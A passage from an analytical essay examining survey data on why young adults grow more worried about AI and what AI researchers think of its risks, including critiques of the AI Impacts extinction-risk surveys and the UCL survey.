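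The rise among the under-30s since 2023 is harder to explain. Ageing can't account for it, because the group covers ages 18 to 29 in every survey. The remaining explanations are that events affected young people differently, or that the group's average opinion changed as younger people entered it and older ones left, which is called cohort replacement.

Pew's figures limit how much replacement can explain. The people aged 18 to 29 in 2026 were born in twelve different years, roughly 1997 to 2008. Those born in the last five of those years were still children in 2021. If the other seven birth years had kept the 2021 figure of 31%, the share of newcomers who would have to be concerned is

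(12 × 55 − 7 × 31) / 5 = 443 / 5 ≈ 89%.

No large group in any of these surveys comes near 89% on this question, so replacement alone cannot explain the rise. The calculation assumes that birth years are equal in size and that 31% of people in the seven still under 30 were concerned in 2021. They might have been more concerned than the five that have since turned 30. But even if 38% of those still under 30 and 21% of those who have left the group were concerned in 2021, 79% of the newcomers would have to be concerned.

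The rise in the latest year was too fast for replacement alone to explain. Between 2025 and 2026, only one of the twelve birth years in the under-30 group changed. If the other eleven had stayed at 47% and every newcomer had been concerned, the group's figure would have reached about 51%, but Pew found 55%. The same calculation for Gallup's question gives at most 41%, but Gallup found 47%. Sampling error could explain either gap alone, but it is less likely to explain both.

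Newcomers to the age group could still account for a good part of the rise. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) describes a January survey in which people chose between two statements, that AI could bring great improvements to their lives or that it posed significant risks to their quality of life through job loss, loss of privacy or abuse of data. Among those aged 18 to 24, 60% chose the statement about risks, compared with 37% of those aged 25 to 34. A single figure for all young adults can hide large differences like this one.

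If Pew's newcomers were also 23 points more concerned than the rest of the under-30s, they would be at about 68% and the others at 45%. Replacement would then account for about 10 of the 24 points the group gained after 2021, and the other 14 would come from people who were already adults and changed their minds. The 23-point gap comes from a different question with different age brackets, so this estimate is rough.

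Pew's figures also show roughly how much concern changed within each birth group. People aged 18 to 29 in 2021 were 23 to 34 in 2026, so seven of their twelve birth years were then in Pew's youngest bracket and five in the next. The estimates below assume that concern is uniform within each bracket.

| Age in 2021 | Concerned in 2021 | Age in 2026 | Concerned in 2026 (estimate) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
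| 18–29 | 31% | 23–34 | 53% | +22 |
| 30–49 | 34% | 35–54 | 50% | +16 |
| 50–64 | 41% | 55–69 | 51% | +10 |
| 65 and over | 43% | 70 and over | 59% | +16 |

Concern rose in every birth group, as a period effect predicts, and seems to have risen most among the people who were youngest in 2021. But if the newest adults are as distinctive as Research!America's survey suggests, the figure for people aged 23 to 34 falls to about 48%, and their increase to about 17 points, similar to that of people who were aged 30 to 49 or over 65. Much of the apparent change of mind among young adults would then come from a more worried group of 18-year-olds entering adulthood each year.

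### Whether using AI explains the age gap

Young adults use AI much more than older people do, and people who use it heavily expect it to do less harm. If use had the same effect at every age, the young should therefore be less negative than the old. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey makes it possible to calculate how much less. Applying the overall negative shares for heavy users (29%), light users (40%) and non-users (54%) to the 18–29 group, of whom 37% were heavy users, 48% light users and 15% non-users, gives

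0.37 × 29 + 0.48 × 40 + 0.15 × 54 ≈ 38%.

The table compares this prediction with the actual result for each age group.

| Age | Heavy users | Light users | Non-users | Predicted negative | Actual negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 37% | 48% | 15% | 38% | 47% |
| 30–49 | 46% | 38% | 16% | 37% | 42% |
| 50–64 | 29% | 51% | 21% | 40% | 40% |
| 65 and over | 21% | 45% | 34% | 42% | 30% |

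Based on use alone, the oldest group should have been about 4 points more negative than the youngest, but it was 17 points less negative. The spring survey gives almost the same result. The predicted figures were 41% for the youngest group and 43% for the oldest, but the actual figures were 53% and 32%. Use alone could explain the 30% among people aged 65 and over in the summer only if nearly all of them were heavy users, and only about a fifth were.

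This rules out the simplest exposure explanation, in which using AI reassures everyone equally. Exposure could still explain the age difference if using AI reassures older people and alarms younger ones. Annenberg doesn't report the attitudes of heavy and light users within each age group, but figures from Gottfried and colleagues suggest that users' experiences differ by age. Among chatbot users, about 30% of those under 30 thought chatbots hurt their creativity, compared with about 23% of those aged 30 to 49 and 9% of those 65 and over. Young adults were also the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support (20%, compared with 2% of the oldest group).

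How often people use chatbots also does little to explain why under-30s are more worried than people aged 30 to 49. In February 2026, 31% of under-30s and 34% of people aged 30 to 49 used chatbots daily, but 48% of under-30s expected AI to harm society, compared with 39% of those aged 30 to 49.

Polling gives little support to the idea that young adults became more worried because they know more about AI. In the March Quinnipiac poll, people who felt they knew a great deal about AI were the most likely to be very concerned (50%, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything). But Gen Z was slightly less likely than the baby boomers to be very concerned (35% against 39%), despite being much more likely to claim a great deal of knowledge (22% against 6%). Gen Z's confidence in its knowledge also didn't grow as it became more worried. In April 2025, 67% felt they knew a good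 amount or a great deal (Quinnipiac University, 2025), compared with 64% a year later. These figures are self-ratings, so they can't show what young people have learned about AI's dangers.

Changes over time provide another test. The next table uses Pew's 2024 and 2026 surveys, though the question about chatbot use changed slightly between them.

| Change from 2024 to 2026, in points | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
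|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots | +11 | +20 | +17 | +11 |
| More concerned than excited | +16 | +4 | −9 | 0 |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs | +12 | +8 | +3 | +5 |

AI use rose by the same amount among the youngest and oldest adults, but concern rose by 16 points among the youngest and not at all among the oldest. Growing use alone therefore cannot explain why young adults became more worried.

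### Jobs and prospects

Expectations about jobs match the changes in concern much better. The four age groups rank in the same order by change in concern and by change in job pessimism, which would happen by chance only one time in 24. Concern rose most among under-30s, whose job pessimism also rose most, and fell among people aged 50 to 64, whose job pessimism rose least. Gallup also found that between 2025 and 2026 the share of under-30s who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%, and the share who thought it would create more fell from 14% to 5%.

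Young adults' worries about work are the best evidence in the age data for the interests explanation. Young adults have most of their working lives ahead of them, so a permanent loss of jobs would cost them more years of income than it would a 60-year-old. Axios' *Youth poll*, a survey of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34 in the summer of 2026, found that 78% thought it would be somewhat or very difficult to find a job. It also found that 27% believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios notes that research suggests fewer jobs have been lost to AI than these answers imply, but a mistaken belief could still make people worried.

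Young workers do not seem especially worried about losing their current jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of Gen Z expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, more than any other generation, but only 26% of employed Gen Z adults were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. The figure was 34% for millennials, 25% for Gen X and 35% for baby boomers. With 800 workers split among these generations, differences of 8 or 9 points could be due to chance, but there is no sign that Gen Z is more worried than the rest. In the Annenberg spring survey, people aged 30 to 49 were the most worried about their own work, at 44%.

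A defender of the interests explanation could reply that these questions measure worry about current jobs rather than future careers. A 21-year-old waiter who is studying accounting may be sure that AI won't wait tables but still fear that no one will hire junior accountants. In the Quinnipiac poll, only 21% of employed Gen Z adults used AI at work, compared with 37% of millennials, so many of them may be in jobs that AI has hardly reached. Young people do report more worry when the question is broader. In YouGov's May poll, 60% of under-30s were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depended on, compared with 51% of all adults. But that question also covers the jobs of parents and partners, so it doesn't isolate fear about a future career.

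Job expectations may help explain why young adults became more worried, but they don't explain why young adults are now more likely to expect AI to harm society than people in midlife, who are just as pessimistic about jobs. In Pew's June survey, between 72% and 74% of every age group under 65 expected fewer jobs. In Gallup's survey, 84% of people aged 45 to 59 expected job losses, compared with 75% of young adults. Yet in February, people aged 30 to 64 were about 10 points less likely than the under-30s to expect AI to harm society.

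Job pessimism may also have risen because young people came to dislike AI for other reasons. Someone who dislikes a technology will probably give more pessimistic answers to any question about it.

### What young people think AI will damage

If the values explanation is right, young adults should be most negative about AI where it threatens things they particularly care about. Annenberg asked about 13 areas of life in its two 2026 surveys, and under-30s were more negative than people aged 65 and over on all 13, by between 8 points (privacy) and 32 points (the environment). The spring survey areas below add to the summer results.

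| Expect a negative effect on (February–March 2026) | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household utility costs | 53% | 43% | 31% | 25% |
| The creative arts | 53% | 50% | 38% | 32% |
| Mental health and well-being | 53% | 55% | 40% | 41% |
| The economy | 45% | 44% | 32% | 29% |
| The effectiveness of government services | 36% | 39% | 23% | 22% |
| Medical research and discoveries | 25% | 19% | 12% | 9% |

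The strongest evidence that values explain the age gap concerns the environment. In Research!America's survey, people aged 18 to 24 were more likely than others to name climate change as the country's most important health issue, and the organisation suggests that data centres' energy and water use may be one reason this group sees AI as a risk. The 28-point gap on utility costs could have a similar source, since older people also pay electricity bills and self-interest alone would not explain such a wide gap.

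Pew reports that adults under 30 also largely think AI will make creativity and human connection harder to find. But people aged 30 to 49 were almost as negative as the under-30s about the creative arts and slightly more negative about mental health. These concerns separate people under 50 from people over 50, whereas the recent rise in general concern was much larger among the under-30s. They therefore explain the disagreement between young and old better than they explain why the youngest adults changed so quickly.

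Young people have also lost trust in the companies that use AI. According to Gallup, the share of under-30s with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% between 2025 and 2026, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Among all adults, trust fell only from 31% to 27%. The timing fits distrust having made young people more worried, but both measures come from the same surveys, so worry about AI could equally have reduced their trust.

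Distrust of the people who lead AI development extends beyond the youngest adults. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Gen Z said these people do not represent their interests, compared with 56% of millennials and 43% of baby boomers. About a quarter of Gen Z and a quarter of millennials trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, compared with 15% of baby boomers.

Gallup reports that its separate research with the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures also found Gen Z adults becoming more negative toward AI even as they adopted it. Values explain this more easily than the idea that use reassures people, because people can find a tool useful and still object to what it does to art, work or the climate. The finding would also fit a generation that uses AI because schools and employers expect it to.

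Party loyalty cannot explain most of the age gap. If every adult under 30 were a Democrat and every adult over 65 a Republican, and each group gave its party's average answers in Annenberg's summer survey, the age gap would be 5 points on AI's overall effect and 21 points on the environment. The actual gaps were 17 and 32 points. Real age groups are much more politically mixed, so party can explain only a small part of the difference.

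Young people's worry about AI could also be part of a wider discontent. In the Axios poll, 48% of people aged 18 to 34 rated the economy as poor and 66% disapproved of President Trump's performance. When asked which party they trusted more on the cost of living, the most common answer was neither (36%). Cyrus Beschloss, whose company Generation Lab ran the poll, described them as "kind of thumbs-down on everything". Wider discontent would help explain why the young were more negative than the old on all 13 of Annenberg's items, but it wouldn't explain why the gap was four times as wide on the environment as on privacy.

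The change is easy to exaggerate. In the same poll, 71% of respondents said they were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier. That is compatible with the 8-point rise in concern that Pew found among under-30s over the past year, because a rise of that size can occur when only a minority change their minds.

### What long-running panels would have to show

To find out whether young adults' worry will last, researchers would need to interview the same people for many years. They could compare people born around 2004, who were 22 in 2026, with people born around 1994, who were 32. If the difference between them is a cohort effect, the younger group should still be more worried than the older one in 2036. If it is an age effect, the younger group's worry should have fallen to the level expected of people in their early thirties, and the new 22-year-olds should be the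 more worried group. A period effect would raise or lower worry in both groups together.

A panel still has the arithmetic problem, because every member gets a year older with each calendar year. Researchers would also have to measure possible causes before attitudes change. The interests explanation would gain support if graduates who failed to find work became more worried than classmates who found work and had previously felt the same about AI. For the exposure explanation to hold, people who took up AI would have to change in a different direction from similar people who didn't. If values are responsible, young people who already cared about the climate or the arts should have turned against AI sooner than others with similar job prospects and AI use.

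The panel would need to recruit new 18-year-olds every year to detect a more worried generation entering adulthood. It would also need many more young members than most surveys have. Annenberg asked the same 1,241 people about AI's overall effect in two surveys, and the margin of error for the change in their views was about 3.7 points. For the roughly 200 members under 30, it would be about 9 points, too large to detect even the 8-point rise that Pew found between 2025 and 2026. Reducing it to 5 points would take nearly 700 young adults who kept answering the same questions.

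## What surveys of AI researchers have found

Surveys find that AI researchers, meaning people who publish or work on AI, expect far more good from AI than the public does but see many of the same dangers. Researchers are a hard test for the explanations so far because few groups have more contact with AI or more to gain from its success. If contact reassured people, or if people played down risks they profit from, researchers should worry much less than the public.

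### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with almost identical questions. The first two surveys went to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022, 738 people responded, 17% of those contacted.

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at any of six leading conferences and journals. They received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses (15%). In a pilot, the team offered one group $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, and another group nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team then extended the offer to everyone. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the invitation described the topic only as "the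 future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI risk would have no special reason to take part.

For the main question about risk, researchers assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the median answer for extremely bad outcomes was 5%, the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very large numbers.

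Still, 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of this group also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

| AI Impacts surveys | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of extremely bad outcomes | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of extremely good outcomes | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Want society to give safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
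| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, but they became slightly less pessimistic about its effects. The mean probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but this does not seem to explain the change, because its respondents from NeurIPS and ICML had very similar opinions to the full sample.

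Each respondent also answered one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Of those asked about future AI advances in general, 47% put the chance at 10% or more, compared with 41% when the question added "within the next 100 years" and 51% when it was about humans being unable to control advanced AI. The last figure should be no higher than the first, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could end humanity. The 4-point difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that respondents treated loss of control as the narrower possibility.

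Researchers gave other harms more weight when asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The share who saw "substantial" or "extreme" cause for concern was 86% for false information such as deepfakes, 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, and 73% each for dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses and for authoritarian rulers controlling their populations. Grace and colleagues note that their question can't separate concern about how likely a scenario is from concern about how bad it would be.

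Seventy percent of respondents said society should give more priority to AI safety research, which the survey defined as work aimed mainly at minimising AI's risks rather than improving its abilities. A separate set of questions asked about the problem that an advanced AI system may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. When asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one.

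Fifty-five percent of the researchers surveyed also said that concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Someone can hold this view and still give extinction a 5% chance, because a risk can be real even if most fears about it are based on misunderstandings.

### The University College London survey

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They chose an open question because they thought that asking for probabilities treats researchers as oracles and hides their uncertainty.

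The team, based at University College London (UCL), collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI-related papers to a large online repository between January 2020 and February 2024. This population was broader than AI Impacts's, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. In June and July 2024, the team invited a random 99,516 of them to take the survey and offered no payment. The team analysed 4,260 of the 5,318 completed responses. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and 81% were men.

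When asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87% of respondents said that the benefits outweighed the risks or that the two were in balance, and 9% said the risks were greater. The open question drew answers from 3,718 people, which the team sorted by hand into categories, none of which dominated.

| Main worry about AI (mid-2024) | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
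| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Development of superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only about 3% named existential risk. That figure depends on how they defined their categories. Their alignment and control category included worry about "making increasingly high-stakes decisions using AI" without knowing whether its aims match ours, and their disempowerment category included worry that humans would eventually lose their power to AI. The last five rows of the table add up to 12%, but the team could give one answer up to three labels, so the share of people with at least one of these worries is between 4% and 12%.

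The same regrouping also enlarges the category of worries about how people use AI. Nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so this category comes out well ahead however the answers are grouped. Some of these answers may also concern very large harms. For example, a fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus would probably count as malicious use, though it is as much about advanced AI risk as a fear of rogue machines is.

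O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Their data only partly support this. In their survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define the term, so respondents may have meant something distant or something fairly ordinary. The team also cites a smaller survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of the 475 responding members thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The two results are compatible if many researchers expected AGI to arrive eventually by some other method. In the AAAI survey, 77% also prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

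### How a 5% risk and a 3% worry fit together

The main results of the two surveys are compatible, although they look contradictory. One is the probability that the typical researcher gives to extinction or something as bad, which is 5%. The other is the share of researchers who name it as their main worry, which is very small. The example below, with five imaginary researchers, shows how both can be true.

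| Researcher | Chance of an extremely bad outcome | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | Hype |
| B | 2% | Misinformation |
| C | 5% | Misuse |
| D | 10% | Jobs |
| E | 28% | Malicious use |

The five probabilities have a median of 5% and a mean of 9%, the same as in the 2023 survey. Two of the five people (40%) gave at least 10%, close to the survey's 38%, but none of them mentions existential risk.

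Researcher C may think that misuse is already happening and will almost certainly get worse, while an extremely bad outcome is unlikely and far off. The open question also allows only one answer, so C could worry a good deal about extinction without the UCL results showing it.

Some tension remains. A 5% chance of losing all eight billion people alive amounts to 400 million expected deaths, 400 times as many as from misuse that was certain to kill a million people. So either researchers, like most people, don't rank their worries by expected deaths, or they don't hold the 5% estimate very firmly.

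The second possibility has some support. Only 10% of the 2023 respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Many of the others probably came up with 5% only because someone asked. The AI Impacts surveys are therefore better evidence of what researchers will accept as possible, and so of whether they would dismiss a warning about extinction. The UCL survey is better evidence of which concerns they would raise unprompted.

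### The dispute over the AI Impacts surveys

The 5% figure made headlines in January 2024, and several AI researchers objected to it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected their criticisms of how the questions were worded, who took part, what expertise they had and who paid for the survey.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. That assumption matters for the main question because someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of building such machines, and a 5% chance of disaster if we do, puts the overall chance at 0.6 × 5% = 3%. But it can't explain the main question's 5%, since the three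 extinction questions asked about future AI advances without that assumption and had medians of 5% or 10%.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" and didn't specify how it would happen. Most of the wordings named no mechanism. The one that did, loss of control, drew slightly higher answers, so the vagueness doesn't seem to have inflated the numbers. But it does make them hard to interpret. AI Impacts concedes that it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction and how much to other disasters. Some respondents commented on risks other than extinction, and the group says that AI researchers it has met often seem more concerned about those. The data therefore don't support the claim that researchers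 see a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

Results from Karger and colleagues, who used a different format and a list of rare events, suggest that a respondent might also write 5% when they mean something far smaller. AI Impacts replies that someone thinking of a tiny number would more naturally write 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as a slip. These points are reasonable, but all four of the group's wordings asked for a percentage, so similar answers to them can't show whether researchers would answer differently in another format.

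AI Impacts itself makes part of the criticism about expertise. Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects, and Dietterich doubts that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". Their forecasts were inconsistent where answers to related questions could be compared. In 2023 they gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. They also put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away when the survey fixed the probability and asked for a date, but 34 years away when it fixed the date and asked for a probability.

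Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers that people had often assumed nobody working in AI worries about existential risk, and that even rough guesses are enough to disprove this. She also argues that policymakers have to guess about the future anyway, so they may as well hear the guesses of people who know the technology. The first argument is stronger. The 5% figure deserves little trust as a forecast, but it is still evidence of what researchers think if it reflects opinions they actually hold. Researchers gave similar answers to four different wordings of the question, which suggests that it roughly does.

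Participation bias is the more serious worry, because 85% of the researchers contacted in 2023 didn't respond. If researchers who fear AI are more willing to answer questions about it, the results could be heavily biased, even though AI Impacts notes that response rates around 10% are normal for surveys with such long mailing lists.

In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If the true median among everyone contacted was below 5%, fewer than half of them held that view, and those who did were at least about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the others (0.58 / 0.42). Response rates of 17.5% and 12.5% would be enough. Response bias of this size is plausible. Women, for example, responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate.

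The finding that many researchers see a substantial risk is much more robust. If researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the share of all those contacted who hold that view would be about 23% instead of 38%, which is still thousands of people.

AI Impacts has several reasons to think the bias was small. The invitation didn't mention risk. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so committed safety advocates can't have produced the figure by responding in large numbers. Bias among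 the less committed is still possible, but they had little way of knowing what the survey would ask.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. The group had expanded its survey from two venues to six and got similar answers from the new ones, but none of the six specialises in ethics. People who attend ethics conferences may well put more weight on discrimination or surveillance than on extinction. Mitchell also suspected that people with less email to answer, who tend to be more junior, were more likely to respond. Seniority made little difference to respondents' estimates of extremely bad outcomes, so any such bias probably had little effect on those estimates.

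Some critics also point out that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that aims to use resources to do as much good as possible and that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. AI Impacts says it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on payments to reduce bias while introducing bias to please its funders. This reply addresses deliberate distortion, but a sincere interest in extinction risk could still influence which questions a survey includes.

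Surveys by other teams are a better check on that. Grace and colleagues describe a 2019 survey in which Baobao Zhang and her colleagues asked 524 machine-learning researchers a similar question. The median estimate of the probability of extremely bad outcomes was 2%. In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers who work on language, 36% agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. These results suggest that AI Impacts didn't create the concern it measured, although the typical researcher's estimate may be nearer 2% than 5%.

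The UCL survey also has weaknesses, which AI Impacts lists. AI Impacts compares its own 15% response rate with 4% for UCL, which is the share of invited people whose answers the UCL team analysed. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for the UCL survey, which counts everyone who started it. Counting only people who finished gives about 5% for UCL and 14% for AI Impacts, so the gap is still large when both rates are calculated the same way. The UCL team did not pay respondents and acknowledges that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to respond. If those people care more than others about ethics and society, the UCL survey may understate worry about extinction, whereas the AI Impacts survey may overstate it.

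### Answers from before 2025

The most recent AI Impacts and UCL answers date from 2023 and 2024, before the AI advances of 2025 and 2026, so they are poor evidence of what researchers think now.

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results. In July 2025, Grace wrote in the forum thread *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace* that they "should be out soon", and the group's methods page still listed them as "coming soon" after that.

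A more recent survey suggests that support for slowing AI development has grown. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In 2023, only 35% had preferred a slower pace. The comparison is rough, because someone might want a brief halt for the riskiest systems while hoping for fast progress elsewhere, and the two surveys may have reached different kinds of researcher.

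In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. Because the petition counts only those who chose to sign, it can't show what share of employees agree, and asking for tools to slow down is a milder request than asking for a slowdown. But the signers said that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, a much more immediate prospect than most of the 2023 respondents had in mind.

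### Researchers and the public

The largest disagreement between researchers and the public is about benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. They found that 57% of the public and 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while 28% of the public and 9% of researchers thought the risks were greater. Some of this gap comes from people without an opinion. Among people who gave one of these two answers, the figures for benefits are 67% and 91%, which narrows the gap from 30 points to 24. On another question, 36% of the public and fewer than 1% of researchers said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives.

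The researchers came from 92 countries and answered about a year later than the public did, so these comparisons are approximate. The UCL team found no substantial differences between UK-based researchers and the others on the main issues.

Bao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, about 8% of those they invited, and asked about risks and benefits separately. They compared the scientists with members of the public and used a statistical method to sort people with similar answers into five groups. O'Donovan and colleagues report the size of each group.

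| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Scientists were much more likely than the public to be simply positive about AI, but they were also about twice as likely to see both high risks and high benefits. These ambivalent scientists outnumbered the positive ones two to one. Asking only whether the benefits outweigh the risks would hide the difference between the two groups, because many people in both would give the same answer.

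The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 1,013 people it called AI experts similarly found them more optimistic about AI than the American public, though both groups wanted more regulation. Support for regulation therefore doesn't depend on expecting AI to go badly, as Quinnipiac's results for the public also suggested.

Researchers and the public largely agree about which harms to expect. In the UCL comparison, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime from a list. Their fourth choices differed, with the public picking worse customer service and researchers picking less social contact. Both groups were also concerned about false information in other 2023 surveys. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of researchers said it was a substantial or extreme concern, and in polls that year about 80% of American voters were concerned about misinformation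 and 85% of citizens about deepfakes.

Researchers and the public also hold similar views on training data. About 46% of the UCL researchers said that AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before training on their text or images, compared with 37% of the British public in another survey. However, a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Excluding those answers, the share is about 49% in each group.

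Researchers were less insistent than the British public that AI systems should explain their decisions, perhaps because they are used to systems that nobody can fully explain. Still, two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. A majority also thought the technology industry has too much say over what AI research is about.

No survey has used the same question and format to measure researchers' and the public's estimates of extinction risk. The researchers' median of 5% falls between the two public medians reported earlier, 2% among the college graduates and 11% in AI Impacts' informal polls. Because wording easily changes the public's estimates, these figures show only that there is no obvious large gap between the groups.

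These comparisons count against the idea that contact with AI makes people see less danger. In a 2023 poll of American voters, the third who had tried AI were less concerned than those who had not. AI researchers, who know AI far better than either group of voters, were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it. The questions differed, so this similarity may be a coincidence, but if familiarity strongly reduced concern, researchers should have been much less concerned than both groups. Researchers more closely resemble heavy users and college graduates, who expect more benefits than other people and often see much the same risks.

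Self-interest explains researchers' attitudes a little better. Their careers depend on AI, and they are unusually hopeful about what it will do. But 70% of them asked for more research on its dangers, which would be unlikely if self-interest also made them ignore those dangers. Researchers may also have been optimistic before they chose the career, as Palm and colleagues' example of graduate students in computing suggests, so self-selection could account for at least part of the difference.

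## Why AI researchers disagree with one another

The median answer to one of AI Impacts' 2023 questions about human extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, but this hides wide disagreement among AI researchers. Kestin and Soares note that the mean was 16.2%. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field contrasts two well-known researchers, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

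### Seniority, employer, region and gender

Experience explains little of the disagreement among AI researchers. Grace and colleagues compared the shares of researchers at each level of seniority who gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

| Respondents in 2023 | At least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes |
|---|---|
| All | 58% |
| Cited at least 100 times | 62% |
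| Cited at least 1,000 times | 59% |
| Cited at least 10,000 times | 56% |
| Started a PhD by 2018 | 59% |
| Started a PhD by 2003 | 55% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48% |

People who had spent longer in their field were less likely to give 5% or more, which is the only hint of a trend. This may be chance, because the median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so the group with 20 years' experience must be small.

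Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, described the opposite pattern at AI companies: "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). This is one person's impression, but it doesn't necessarily contradict the survey. Senior staff may see unreleased models and internal test results that a professor with 10,000 citations may not see.

Researchers in companies and universities gave the same median estimates of danger: 5% for extremely bad outcomes, and 5% when asked directly about extinction. If interests explained the disagreement, those in companies should see less danger. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful, with a median of about 13% for extremely good outcomes, compared with 10% in academia. They were also less likely to take the survey, so those who did may not be typical.

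Company researchers seem more impatient with other people's fears. In the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found them more likely than other researchers to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, though about as likely to say that most people don't understand those risks. When asked for their main worry, 7% of company researchers named hype, compared with 4% of those in universities and research organisations. Almost none named the environment, compared with 2% of the university group. Employees of companies that need large data centres may prefer not to think about energy use, but self-interest would not lead them to worry more about hype, which helps their employers raise money.

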